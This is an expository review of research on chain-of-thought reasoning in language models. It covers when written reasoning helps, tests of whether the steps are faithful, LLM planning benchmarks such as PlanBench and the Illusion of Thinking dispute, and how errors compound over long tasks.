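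Training can also fail to produce a good chain of thought. The same researchers trained small networks to write the running result after every element of a list from A5, the set of 60 rearrangements, and these networks were always right on lists of up to 128 elements. Qwen3-32B, a far larger model, was given the task in words and was right only 62% of the time on four elements and 29% on eight, even with its full chain of thought. Its prompt listed where each rotation takes an object from each of 60 orientations, so every step required finding the right entry in a long table. One written step per element would have been enough in principle, but the model didn't carry out those steps reliably.

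Nye and colleagues found that a scratchpad lowered a model's accuracy when training data was scarce. They trained the model on 374 Python problems and tested it on predicting the output of other programs. It scored 5% with a scratchpad and 10% without one.

### When written reasoning helps

Most questions people ask a model mix remembered facts with a few dependent steps. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, published in August 2026, compares short and long answers on five standard benchmarks. It tests three small models from 2024, Qwen-2.5 with 7 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion, none of which has a hidden reasoning phase.

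In one condition, the model was instructed to answer directly, with a limit of 32 tokens on most tasks. The limit was 64 tokens for MATH, a set of competition math problems, and 256 for HumanEval, where the model writes short Python functions. In the other condition, the model reasoned in writing with a limit of 2,048 tokens. MMLU covers 57 subjects from school to professional level, and ARC-Challenge is a set of difficult science questions. Each cell below gives accuracy with a direct answer, then with written reasoning.

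| Benchmark | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | Qwen 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 23%, 91% | 14%, 74% | 40%, 94% |
| MATH | 17%, 84% | 5%, 63% | 32%, 87% |
| MMLU | 74%, 79% | 69%, 71% | 82%, 84% |
| ARC-Challenge | 91%, 91% | 82%, 86% | 95%, 95% |
| HumanEval | 74%, 46% | 52%, 61% | 62%, 85% |

Written reasoning greatly improved the maths scores and made little difference on MMLU and ARC-Challenge. The more steps a problem needed, the more it helped. On GSM8K problems with one calculation, Qwen 32B scored 54% directly and 98% with reasoning. On those with seven or more, of which there were only 14, it scored 7% and 93%. The gains were about as large on a version of GSM8K with different names and numbers, so memorised answers don't explain the pattern.

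The author had predicted that extra writing would lower scores on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, and it didn't. But these two results are weak evidence about the architecture, because the models had little room to improve on ARC-Challenge and had probably seen many of the questions from both benchmarks during training.

The only statistically significant harm was on HumanEval, where Qwen 7B's score fell from 74% to 46%. The author could not explain the drop. The HumanEval scores may be unreliable, because the paper reports a score of 62% for Qwen 32B's direct answers, but its breakdown of the same answers by difficulty averages about 16%.

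A short limit also doesn't force the model to answer in a single pass, as the paper acknowledges. The working for a two-step sum fits into 32 tokens, so the direct scores on easy problems may be higher than they would be with a true single pass. This design also can't show whether the written results help or only the extra computation does, because the long condition provides both.

### What can be cut from a chain

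Long reasoning is slow, expensive and takes up the context window, so there is a strong incentive to shorten it. He and colleagues proved a limit on how far this can go. Suppose a procedure of fixed depth could look at the question and write chains much like the model's own. A model could then read such a chain and answer in one more pass, and the whole process would still have fixed depth. They express the consequence as

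accuracy − ceiling ≤ η

where the ceiling is the best accuracy that any fixed-depth circuit of the relevant size can reach on the task. The imitation error η measures how far the imitated chains are from the real ones, from 0 if they are indistinguishable to 1 if they never overlap.

For long lists from A5, the ceiling is about 1/60, so a model with 90% accuracy must write chains that differ from any such imitation by at least 0.88. The number of rounds in which its tokens build on one another must grow with the length of the list. No training method can reduce this work to a fixed number of tokens, and feeding back a fixed number of hidden vectors instead of words has the same limit.

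He and colleagues conclude that a model can safely leave out of its chain of reasoning everything except the steps that depend on earlier steps. In the ball problem, a model might write "Next I apply rule 1, which moves the ball in box 3 to box 4" for each ball, but the digits alone give later steps the same information. The model can also stop once it has a correct answer, if it can tell that it has one.

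A model should also be able to write down only every second or third result, provided it can do the steps in between in one pass. This would shorten a chain by a constant factor, which the theorem allows. However, when He and colleagues trained small networks to write only every k-th result, accuracy stayed at chance for every chain shorter than the list. A four-layer network had learned to track about 30 elements in one pass when it was given the correct result at every position, so training probably provided too little information when results were missing. An experimenter should check that the model can handle a larger step before asking for one.

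Text that looks redundant may also be useful. *ARBOR* (2026) cites earlier work in which removing apparent repetition before the answer reduced accuracy. This might be partly because a repeated line puts an old result close to where the model next uses it.

The length of a reasoning chain alone is a poor guide to what to cut. *Reasoning about Reasoning* cites a finding that longer chains are associated with lower accuracy on maths and science questions. But harder problems tend to produce both longer chains and more mistakes, so the correlation doesn't show that length causes errors.

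### Whether the written steps do the work

A model might write plausible steps while getting its answer some other way. The simplest way to check is to let it finish reasoning, replace the text and make it answer at once. When He and colleagues did this with their small A5 networks, accuracy fell from 100% to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1 in 60 expected from guessing.

They then tested four thinking models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems. Replacing the reasoning with filler lowered accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points on the 2024 problems from AIME, a harder mathematics competition. The models still solved 13% to 33% of the MATH-500 problems without the reasoning, so it may have been unnecessary for those problems.

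Shuffling the sentences of a finished chain of reasoning changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. This doesn't show that the order of the reasoning is unimportant, because one of the sentences usually states the answer and the model only has to find it. Shuffling individual tokens lowered accuracy to the level of an empty chain, even though the answer still appeared in 33% to 45% of the texts.

Cutting the reasoning short gave similar results. Given only the first half of its reasoning, Qwen3-32B solved 33% of the 2024 AIME problems, and that half already contained the answer for 38% of them. Given the first three-quarters, it solved 60%, and the answer was already there for 68%. These tests show that the model needs the text to answer, but they largely measure whether the text already contains the answer.

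Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked at single steps. They introduced an error, such as changing "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32", deleted everything after it and measured the model's preference for the correct answer over the best wrong one. Their score is the percentage of this margin that the model loses:

score = 100 × (margin with the original chain − margin with the altered chain) / |margin with the original chain|

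On GSM8K, the average score was about 97 for Llama-3.1-8B, 96 for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and 61 for Gemma-2-9B, so all three relied on the written arithmetic. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented creatures, Gemma got 99% of the answers right but scored −52. Errors in its reasoning made it more confident in the correct answer, so it evidently had another way of reaching that answer.

Ye and colleagues conclude that a step's influence peaks 70% to 85% of the way through a chain and that later steps contribute little, but their results fit this only loosely. The most influential step was the fifth or sixth of eight on GSM8K and between the ninth and eleventh of twelve on a bracket-matching task. On PrOntoQA it was the last of sixteen for two of the three models. The method also deletes every step after the one it scores, so a low score may only mean that the earlier steps were enough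 to find the answer. The study used 100 examples per task and models of under 10 billion parameters, so the percentages shouldn't be used as a rule for where to cut a chain.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) also reports that thinking models reach a point after which further steps have little effect on the final answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) finds that steps with a real effect on success are much more common when thinking mode is off than when it is on. The models wrote from dozens of steps to just over a hundred with thinking mode off, and from hundreds to over a thousand with it on.

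On the other hand, *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) finds signs that the first and last steps have special influence. It measures how the probability of each part of the text depends on the parts before it, so it can detect effects on later reasoning as well as on the answer. A final line that states the result would have a large effect on the answer, even if the lines before it only rechecked what the model had already found.

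The result of such a test also depends on whether the experimenter keeps the lines after the altered one. Suppose an experimenter alters line 3 of the worked ball problem but leaves line 6 as it is. The model can read the right answer from line 6, so line 3 appears to have no effect, although the model needed it to write line 4. The experimenter should instead delete everything after the altered line and let the model continue.

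The effect is easy to predict in the ball problem. Swapping the first two digits of line 3 turns "1 2 5 4 3" into "2 1 5 4 3". If the model works from its written state, it will finish with "3 2 1 5 4", which is the correct answer with A and B exchanged. If it still gives "2 3 1 5 4", it has either noticed the error and gone back to an earlier line or worked out the positions without relying on line 3. Its text may show whether it went back. Repeating the test at different lines, with lists longer than the model can handle in one pass, shows how far its answers depend on what it wrote.

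## Getting a correct plan from the model

When a model plans, it has to choose the steps as well as follow them, whereas the rules determine every step when it follows a ball through five boxes. A legal step can block the goal, and this may not become clear until several lines later. Most research on this uses puzzles with exact rules, because a program can then check every step of the answer.

### A problem with four blocks

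A classical planning problem consists of an initial state, a goal and a set of actions. A state is the set of facts that hold at one moment. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can take it, and effects, which are the facts it adds and deletes. Taking action a in state s gives

new state = (s − facts that a deletes) ∪ facts that a adds

A plan is valid if its actions lead from the initial state to one that satisfies the goal, and each action's preconditions hold when it is executed.

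Blocksworld is the standard example. A hand moves blocks on a table, one at a time. It can pick up a block from the table or unstack it from another block if the hand is empty and the block is clear, meaning nothing is on top of it. It can then put the block down on the table or stack it on another clear block. Putting a block down, for example, has the precondition that the hand is holding it. The action deletes that fact and adds three others: the block is on the table, the block is clear and the hand is empty.

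In *PlanBench*, Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-4 a problem in which a red block is on a blue one and a yellow block is on an orange one. The goal is to have the orange block on the red one. Suppose a model starts by moving yellow onto red. The move is legal and frees the orange block, but it covers the red one, so orange can't be placed on it. The model can fix this by going back to the start and putting yellow on the table instead. In the working below, each move combines two actions, lifting a block and setting it down.

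| Line | Move | State after the move | Check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | | red on blue; yellow on orange | |
| 1 | yellow onto red | yellow on red on blue; orange | red is covered, go back to the start |
| 2 | yellow to the table | red on blue; yellow; orange | red and orange are clear, go on |
| 2.1 | orange onto red | orange on red on blue; yellow | goal reached |

The finished plan has four actions: unstack yellow, put it down, pick up orange and stack it on red. To go back, the model only has to write more text, because no real block has moved yet. It could also have kept the wrong move and then shifted yellow from red to the table, which would give a valid plan with six actions. GPT-4's answer also had six actions, but because it unnecessarily moved the red block to the table as well.

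### Searching within the text

The working above is a small search. The model proposes a move, checks its preconditions against the last state it wrote, writes the new state and compares it with the goal. If the move doesn't help, the model returns to an earlier line. It can also use the written states to reject a move that leads back to one of them. Without that check, it could shift the yellow block back and forth indefinitely.

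How much text this takes depends on the branching factor, which is the number of moves available in a state. The example starts with four, since yellow and red can each go to the table or onto the other. If every state had four moves, there would be 16 sequences of two moves and about a million sequences of ten. Larger problems also tend to have more moves per state. With ten blocks side by side on the table, 90 moves are possible.

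A list of tried states helps a great deal, because many sequences of moves lead to the same arrangement. But the number of arrangements grows quickly, from 73 with four blocks to 501 with five, 4,051 with six and about 59 million with ten. If each arrangement takes a line of 40 tokens, listing all of them for six blocks takes about 162,000 tokens, more than the 131,072 that fit into the context window of gpt-oss-120b.

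Except on tiny problems, a model can't search exhaustively in text, so it has to either guess well which move to try first or know a method that makes search unnecessary. In Blocksworld, one such method is to put every block on the table, then build the goal stacks from the bottom up. This always works if the goal is possible, and it never requires backtracking. A model that has learned this method can produce valid plans for hundreds of blocks while making hardly any decisions.

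### The case that language models cannot plan

The best-known critics of planning by language models are Subbarao Kambhampati and his group at Arizona State University. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue that language models can neither plan nor check their own plans. They say a model approximately retrieves plans from its training data, and nothing ensures that the steps fit together. They think many people who claim otherwise mistake knowledge about planning for executable plans. A model's plan for a wedding may look convincing because nobody runs it line by line, and the people involved sort out any conflicts between the steps.

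The group built PlanBench, a test suite, to remove that ambiguity. A program generates a problem in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, and a template turns it into English. Software converts the model's answer back into formal actions, and a validator runs them. The suite has eight kinds of test. One requires any valid plan, and another requires an optimal one. The other six cover related skills, such as judging a given plan, predicting the result of some actions or replanning after an unexpected change.

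On 600 Blocksworld problems, GPT-4 produced a valid plan 34% of the time and an optimal plan 33% of the time. It correctly predicted the state after a given list of actions 32% of the time. The prediction score supports the critics, because if GPT-4 had built its plans by working out each state in turn, it should have been able to do the same for a list of actions it was given. The scoring may have been stricter on that test, though, since the model had to report the full resulting state.

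The group also disguised the problems. In "Mystery Blocksworld", picking up a block becomes "attack", stacking it becomes "overcome", and a clear block has the property "province". The prompt still defines every action in full, and a conventional planning program does equally well on both versions. GPT-4's score fell to 4.3%, or 2% when random strings replaced the names. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that GPT-4 reached only 10% even with a key for translating the words back.

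The evidence on self-checking came from graph colouring, where the task is to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. GPT-4 was no better at checking colourings than at producing them. Letting it criticise and revise its own answers lowered its score, because it rejected correct colourings it had already found and replaced them with wrong ones.

Kambhampati and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that a system that takes constant time per token can't be doing principled reasoning, because hard problems need more work than easy ones. This is a good argument about a single forward pass, but it is much weaker once the model may write at length before it answers, as Merrill and Sabharwal's results on chains of thought show. Kambhampati's group anticipated this objection and replied that step-by-step prompting changes the original problem.

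LLM-Modulo is a proposed loop in which the model suggests a plan and external programs check it. If a checker finds a fault, the system sends the model a description of it and asks for another attempt. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) recommends that the checker also certify the final plan. With a sound checker, the system never accepts an invalid plan, although it may fail to find a valid one. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati cite scores of 82% for this approach on a subset of the Blocksworld problems and 70% on Logistics, where trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages.

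The loop is a good choice for anyone who needs a reliable plan, but someone has to write the checker, which is easy for Blocksworld and may be a lot of work elsewhere. The high scores also measure the model and checker together, so they don't show what the model can do with only its own text.

### Showing the model how to search

In *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them*, Sel, Jia and Jin (2025) attribute much of the failure to the prompts. The usual worked examples go straight to a solution, so a model that imitates them never backtracks to try a different step. They tested this on the Game of 24, in which the player uses arithmetic to combine four numbers into 24. There are up to 48 possible first steps, so the first attempt usually fails. Models shown only straight solutions tended to write a neat calculation and wrongly claim that it gave 24.

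An earlier method, Algorithm of Thoughts (AoT), used examples with dead ends and backtracking. This helped, but models often lost track of the current state. In one Blocksworld trace, the model returned to the starting position and then tried to lift block E off block B, although E was on B only in the branch it had just abandoned.

The improved version, AoT+, has the model write out the whole state after each move and label it with a number such as 1.2.1, much like the working above. The model can then resume from an earlier position by reading one line instead of reconstructing the state from the moves. The example searches don't have to be skilful. Sel and colleagues spliced together random pieces of four failed attempts and one successful one, ending each example with the steps that reached the goal. On the Game of 24, prompts with random searches scored 70%, and prompts with hand-written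 searches scored 71%.

| Method | GPT-4, Blocksworld | GPT-4, Logistics | Llama 3.1 405B, Blocksworld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain of thought | 35% | 14% | 25% |
| AoT | 45% | 24% | 35% |
| LLM-Modulo, with an external checker | 82% | 70% | 34% |
| AoT+ | 82% | 80% | 77% |

GPT-4's weights were the same in every row, so the earlier scores of about 35% reflected the prompt as much as the model. AoT+ also used about a third as many tokens as LLM-Modulo on Blocksworld. The method needs a capable model, though. The smallest Llama, with 8 billion parameters, improved only from 4% to 5%.

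The comparison with the external checker is less convincing. With a sound checker, the loop should do at least as well as a single attempt from the same prompt, because the checker accepts a correct first plan. Yet Claude scored 19% with the loop and 43% with a plain chain of thought. Something else in the set-up, perhaps the prompt or the required format, probably lowered the loop's score.

GPT-4's answers on Blocksworld with AoT+ averaged 313 tokens, including the search. That is enough for perhaps a dozen states, so the model was making good guesses about what to try and correcting a few of them. This works for small problems, but it doesn't show that a model could solve a large one by searching.

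### Thinking models and classical planners

Thinking models write searches of this kind without being shown how. Kambhampati's group tested OpenAI's o1-preview within a week of its release in September 2024. It solved 97.8% of the 600 Blocksworld problems, 52.8% of the Mystery versions and 37.3% of the versions with random names. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports similar results in a second domain with more branching, where the model solved 94% of plain problems and 52% of disguised ones. Larger problems were much harder, and o1-preview solved only 23.6% of 110 Blocksworld problems with 6 to 20 blocks, whose shortest plans had 20 to 40 steps.

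Those scores are now mainly of historical interest. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used much harder problems, with 45 new ones in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, and some needed more than a thousand steps. The paper's revised version includes Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 2026.

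Each prompt contained the rules and the problem in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. The models had no tools and got no feedback. A validator checked their final plans, and any valid plan counted as a solution. The conventional planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory for each problem. In the disguised versions, random strings replaced all names.

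| System | Solved out of 360 | Solved when disguised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a competition winner | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar, a competition winner | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA, a common baseline | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

A lead of 11 problems over Scorpion Maidu is small and might disappear if the planner had more time or memory. The models did best in domains with repetitive action patterns. In Spanner, one such domain, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 30. In Rovers, however, Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The planners run on one processor core and typically finish within seconds, while the models need large clusters of specialised chips.

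Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the claim that language models can't plan. The best model solved more than two-thirds of a difficult set with only its own written reasoning, and it solved just 14 fewer problems when the names were disguised. The critics are right that a model can't guarantee a correct plan, since Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to give a valid one for 115 problems. Anyone who needs a correct plan should run a checker wherever one exists.

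### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

After o1-preview but before these results, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, made the widely publicised claim that thinking models fail completely beyond a certain level of difficulty. The study tested several models of early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on four puzzles that can be made any size, mostly with 25 attempts at each size and up to 64,000 tokens.

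In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In Checker Jumping, two rows of n pieces change places by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The fourth puzzle is Blocksworld.

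Models with thinking switched on did better than their non-thinking counterparts at medium difficulty, but accuracy for both fell to almost zero as the puzzles got harder. The collapse began at seven or eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi (127 or 255 moves), four pieces on each side in Checker Jumping (24 moves), and three pairs in River Crossing (11 moves). The thinking models also wrote less reasoning as they approached the collapse, although they had plenty of tokens left.

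*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, objected that the tests had confused practical limits with failures of reasoning. Some models had written that they were cutting a list of moves short to save space. River Crossing also has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so the study had marked models wrong for not solving puzzles that had no solution.

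The objection about River Crossing was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases from their revised version, along with the Tower of Hanoi above 12 disks. But output limits can't explain the collapse at eight disks. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, the full solution takes about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit. A decision to stop early wouldn't explain a wrong move either, and with eight disks the first wrong move typically came at around move 40. Random sampling wasn't the main cause, because DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed at eight disks when it always chose the most probable token.

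Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and found very high accuracy in a small number of trials. This shows that the models knew the method, but it is little evidence about whether they could find a plan, because the program is a standard programming exercise.

A better defence of the models is that the Tower of Hanoi hardly tests planning. The method determines every move, so a player who knows it only has to carry out the moves without losing track of the disks. Apple's data support this. When the researchers put the algorithm in the prompt, the models still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes in both the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. If the models had lacked a plan, supplying one should have helped. *LEAD* (2026) uses these two puzzles as tests of execution, with the best strategy in the prompt. A system that made a separate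 model call for each move has completed more than a million moves of the Tower of Hanoi.

This defence doesn't work for River Crossing. A solution for three pairs has only 11 moves, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong after about four. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing solutions are rarer on the web, so the models had seen fewer of them in training. If so, the failure is evidence that the models were recalling solutions from training.

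Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, making ten attempts at each size. The model easily solved River Crossing with two or three pairs and a boat for two. With a boat for four, it reliably took even 100 pairs across, in up to 200 moves. That version has an easy repeating pattern, in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back. The model struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences work. The number of moves was therefore a poor guide to how hard the plan was to find.

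On the Tower of Hanoi, the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each prompt from the position reached so far. It still failed from about eight disks, so the length of the answers wasn't the only problem. However, a model that starts from a half-finished position also has to work out which step of the method comes next, which would be clear if it had just written the earlier moves. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to have trouble at four disks. In most attempts they made no illegal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal. A list of tried states should prevent this kind of loop.

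None of these models is current. GPT-5 has since found a valid plan of 1,729 steps in one of the domains that Corrêa and colleagues used. The puzzle was different, but the result shows that the collapse at 100 to 200 moves was not a general limit on the length of plans that language models can write.

### Telling a constructed plan from a retrieved one

A model that produces a valid plan may have reproduced a memorized one, perhaps with the names changed, applied a general method it learned, or worked the plan out for this problem. Experimenters have several ways to tell these apart, though none is conclusive by itself.

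Disguising the names in a planning problem is the easiest way to test whether a model relies on familiar wording. A large drop in score, such as GPT-4's from 34% to 4%, suggests that it does. A small drop is harder to interpret, because the model may still recognise the domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning shows that it consistently recognised four of the eight domains from their structure, including Blocksworld. But recognition doesn't seem to explain its score, because the score fell by seven problems in the four domains it recognised and by seven in the four it never identified.

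Disguise can also make a problem harder for reasons unrelated to memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer reasoning on the disguised problems and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, so an experimenter should check whether failed attempts hit the limit. Also changing a rule is useful because it can make a remembered plan invalid. If stacks in the four-block example can be at most two blocks high, the four-action plan no longer works and the shortest plan has six actions.

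The standard PlanBench problems have been public for years, so a model's training data may include them. Testing on new problems, which a short program can generate at random, prevents the model from simply recalling a memorized answer. The new set should include problems much larger than the published ones. A model may still solve new problems with a method it has learned. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, often solved Blocksworld problems by first putting all the blocks on the table, which works equally well on new problems.

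Asking for the shortest plan makes that method fail on many problems. In the four-block example, it gives GPT-4's six-action answer, while the shortest plan leaves red on blue and takes only four actions. The experimenter should choose problems where the method's plan is longer than the shortest one, and state in the prompt that the plan must be as short as possible. With five blocks, a program can find the shortest plan almost instantly by trying all sequences of one move, then two, and so on. Finding it becomes very hard with large numbers of blocks, and Corrêa and colleagues report that classical planners still have a decisive advantage over language models at finding optimal plans.

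A plan's length can also show that the model never checked it. In *BeyondBench* (2025), Qwen3-4B, a small model, tried to solve the Tower of Hanoi with seven disks. At move 23 it put disk 5 on top of disk 3, which is illegal. It continued to move 63, then wrote that all the disks were in place. Seven disks need at least 127 moves, and 63 is the minimum for six, so the model may have been following the pattern of a solution for fewer disks.

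Impossible goals test whether a model can do more than recall a plan. A model can show that a problem is solvable by giving one plan that works, but to show that a problem is unsolvable, it must either cover every state it could reach or find a reason why no plan can succeed. In the four-block example, adding "yellow on red" to the goal "orange on red" makes the goal impossible, because only one block fits directly on another.

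Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati made 100 Blocksworld problems impossible by adding a condition to each goal. In 2024, o1-preview identified 27% of them as impossible. It gave a full plan for 54% and an empty plan without explanation for the rest. With random names, it identified only 16% of the impossible problems and wrongly called 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible. Newer models may do much better, but a test of them should also mix solvable and impossible problems, and require a reason whenever the model says that no plan exists. Otherwise a model could score well on the impossible problems by calling every difficult problem impossible.

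## Carrying out a long plan without losing track

A correct plan of a thousand steps is only useful if the model can carry out all of them. How far it gets depends on how often it makes mistakes and on what happens after the first one. Even a model that seldom makes mistakes will probably make one somewhere in a thousand steps, and in a task like following a ball through five boxes, one wrong line usually makes every later line wrong.

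### From step accuracy to horizon length

Suppose a model carries out each step correctly with probability p, whatever happened at earlier steps, and never corrects a mistake. It then completes two steps without error with probability p × p, and H steps with probability p^H. Its horizon length for a success rate s is the number of steps at which this probability falls to s. Setting p^H = s and taking logarithms gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), so

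H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of 50%, ln(s) is −0.693. A step accuracy of 99% gives ln(p) = −0.01005, so the horizon is about 69 steps.

| Step accuracy | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success | Horizon at 90% success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 1,054 |

When errors are rare, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the per-step error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* uses this to argue that short tests can hide progress. A rise in per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks trivial on a short test, but it makes the horizon ten times longer.

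A window of 131,072 tokens has room for about 16,000 rules of the ball problem. By the formula, a model has an even chance of getting through them all without a mistake only if its error rate is at most about one in 23,000 steps.

### LeCun's argument that errors doom language models

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the same formula in slides for a March 2023 debate to argue that autoregressive language models, which write one token at a time, are "doomed". LeCun (2023), in a thread about the slides, defines e as the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, or 37% for 100 tokens when e is 1%. Training can make e smaller, but LeCun thinks only a non-autoregressive model would solve the problem. He repeated the claim in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls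 auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) points out that the argument's algebra is correct, so the dispute is about its assumptions. These are that every token has the same error rate, that errors are independent and that the model can't recover from an error. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) notes that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

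Error rates differ between tokens. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) separates a small number of key tokens from the rest, which grammar and context almost fully determine. If 20 of 1,000 tokens each have a 1% chance of error and the others are never wrong, the whole answer is correct 82% of the time. If all 1,000 had a 1% chance of error, it would be correct less than 0.01% of the time. This is a good reply to the argument that errors compound with length in long prose, but it helps less with long execution tasks. Every step of the ball problem contains at least one token that the model can get wrong, so the number of key tokens grows with the number of steps.

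Errors aren't independent either, which can make long runs succeed more often than the formula predicts. Suppose half of all runs have no errors and the other half have a step accuracy of 98%. The average step accuracy is 99%, for which the formula predicts 13% success over 200 steps, but about 51% of the runs would succeed.

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) found that runs failed at a higher rate early in a long task than later. The task was to process a ledger of 400 records, writing one short line for each. Of 20 runs with Qwen3-32B, five went wrong within the first 25 steps and six had no errors. If a quarter of the remaining runs had failed in every 25 steps, only about 1% would have reached the end without an error. The sample is small, and the pattern was much weaker in the 8-billion-parameter model.

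The assumption that errors are permanent is the weakest of the three. A comment on the forum post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* points out that a model reasoning in writing can state a wrong answer, find the mistake and correct it. In that case, more text makes a correct answer more likely. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) formalizes the compounding argument but assumes that later tokens never undo an error, so it doesn't cover this case.

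Even a modest chance of correcting errors makes a large difference over a long run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. At each step, an error-free run has a 3% chance of making an error, and a run with an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If errors are never corrected, about 10% of runs avoid permanent failure for 100 steps. If a run with an error also has a 25% chance of correcting it at each step, about 60% do.

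LeCun's argument therefore describes tasks in which every step can go wrong and nothing corrects the errors, but it doesn't show that long outputs must fail.

### A running sum with the plan supplied

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* tests execution alone by giving the model everything else it needs. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 five-letter words. The plan is also supplied, as one or more words at each turn, so the model has nothing to choose. It adds the words' values to a running total and replies with the new total. In one example with two words per turn, "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" −31, so the total is 57. The next two words, "doubt" at −64 and "cable" at −32, bring it to −39.

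The researchers scored each turn against the model's previous total, even if that total was wrong. A model that wrote 67 instead of 57, and then wrote −29, would get credit for the second turn but not for the whole task.

Seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models received one word per turn and had to answer directly. All except the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, and larger models stayed accurate for more turns. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. If task accuracy equals step accuracy raised to the number of turns, its average step accuracy was at most about 95.5%.

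Near-perfect accuracy on the first turn is unsurprising, because the total starts at zero and the model only has to copy a value from the dictionary. In separate tests, models were almost perfect at looking up values and at adding two numbers, even over long runs. They slowly got worse when they kept a running total of numbers that the researchers supplied directly, and did worst when they also had to look the numbers up. The difficulty seems to come from updating the total while doing something else.

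Answers in the wrong format also counted as errors and made up around 10% of the total for most models. Qwen3-8B did worse because it wrote out its working, such as "39 + 51 = 90", where the test allowed only the answer.

### How earlier mistakes cause later ones

Accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on, even though each turn needed the same work. The cause could be the longer context or the models' own earlier mistakes. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If accuracy is lower than at the start even after a fully correct history, earlier mistakes can't explain the drop. The history is equally long each time, so any further drop as the share of wrong answers rises is due to the mistakes.

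Both length and errors in the history reduced accuracy. Very large models, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, so size largely removed the effect of length. But their accuracy still fell steadily as the researchers added errors to the history. This is self-conditioning, the tendency of a model to make more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors.

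A likely reason is that pretraining teaches a model to continue whatever text it has. This is how a model can learn a task from a few worked examples, and larger models are better at it. If the context is full of wrong totals, another wrong total is a plausible continuation. The researchers suggest this explanation but didn't test it directly. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports a similar effect outside arithmetic. After seeing wrong answers in their context, models often repeated them and became more confident, even when the wrong answers were picked at random.

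Older research on text generation describes a related problem called exposure bias, in which a model trains on correct text but then has to continue its own. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) uses results from imitation learning to bound the resulting error. If the average error rate over T steps is ε, the total error is between εT, if errors don't accumulate, and εT² in the worst case. For 100 steps at 0.1%, that is between 0.1 and 10 errors.

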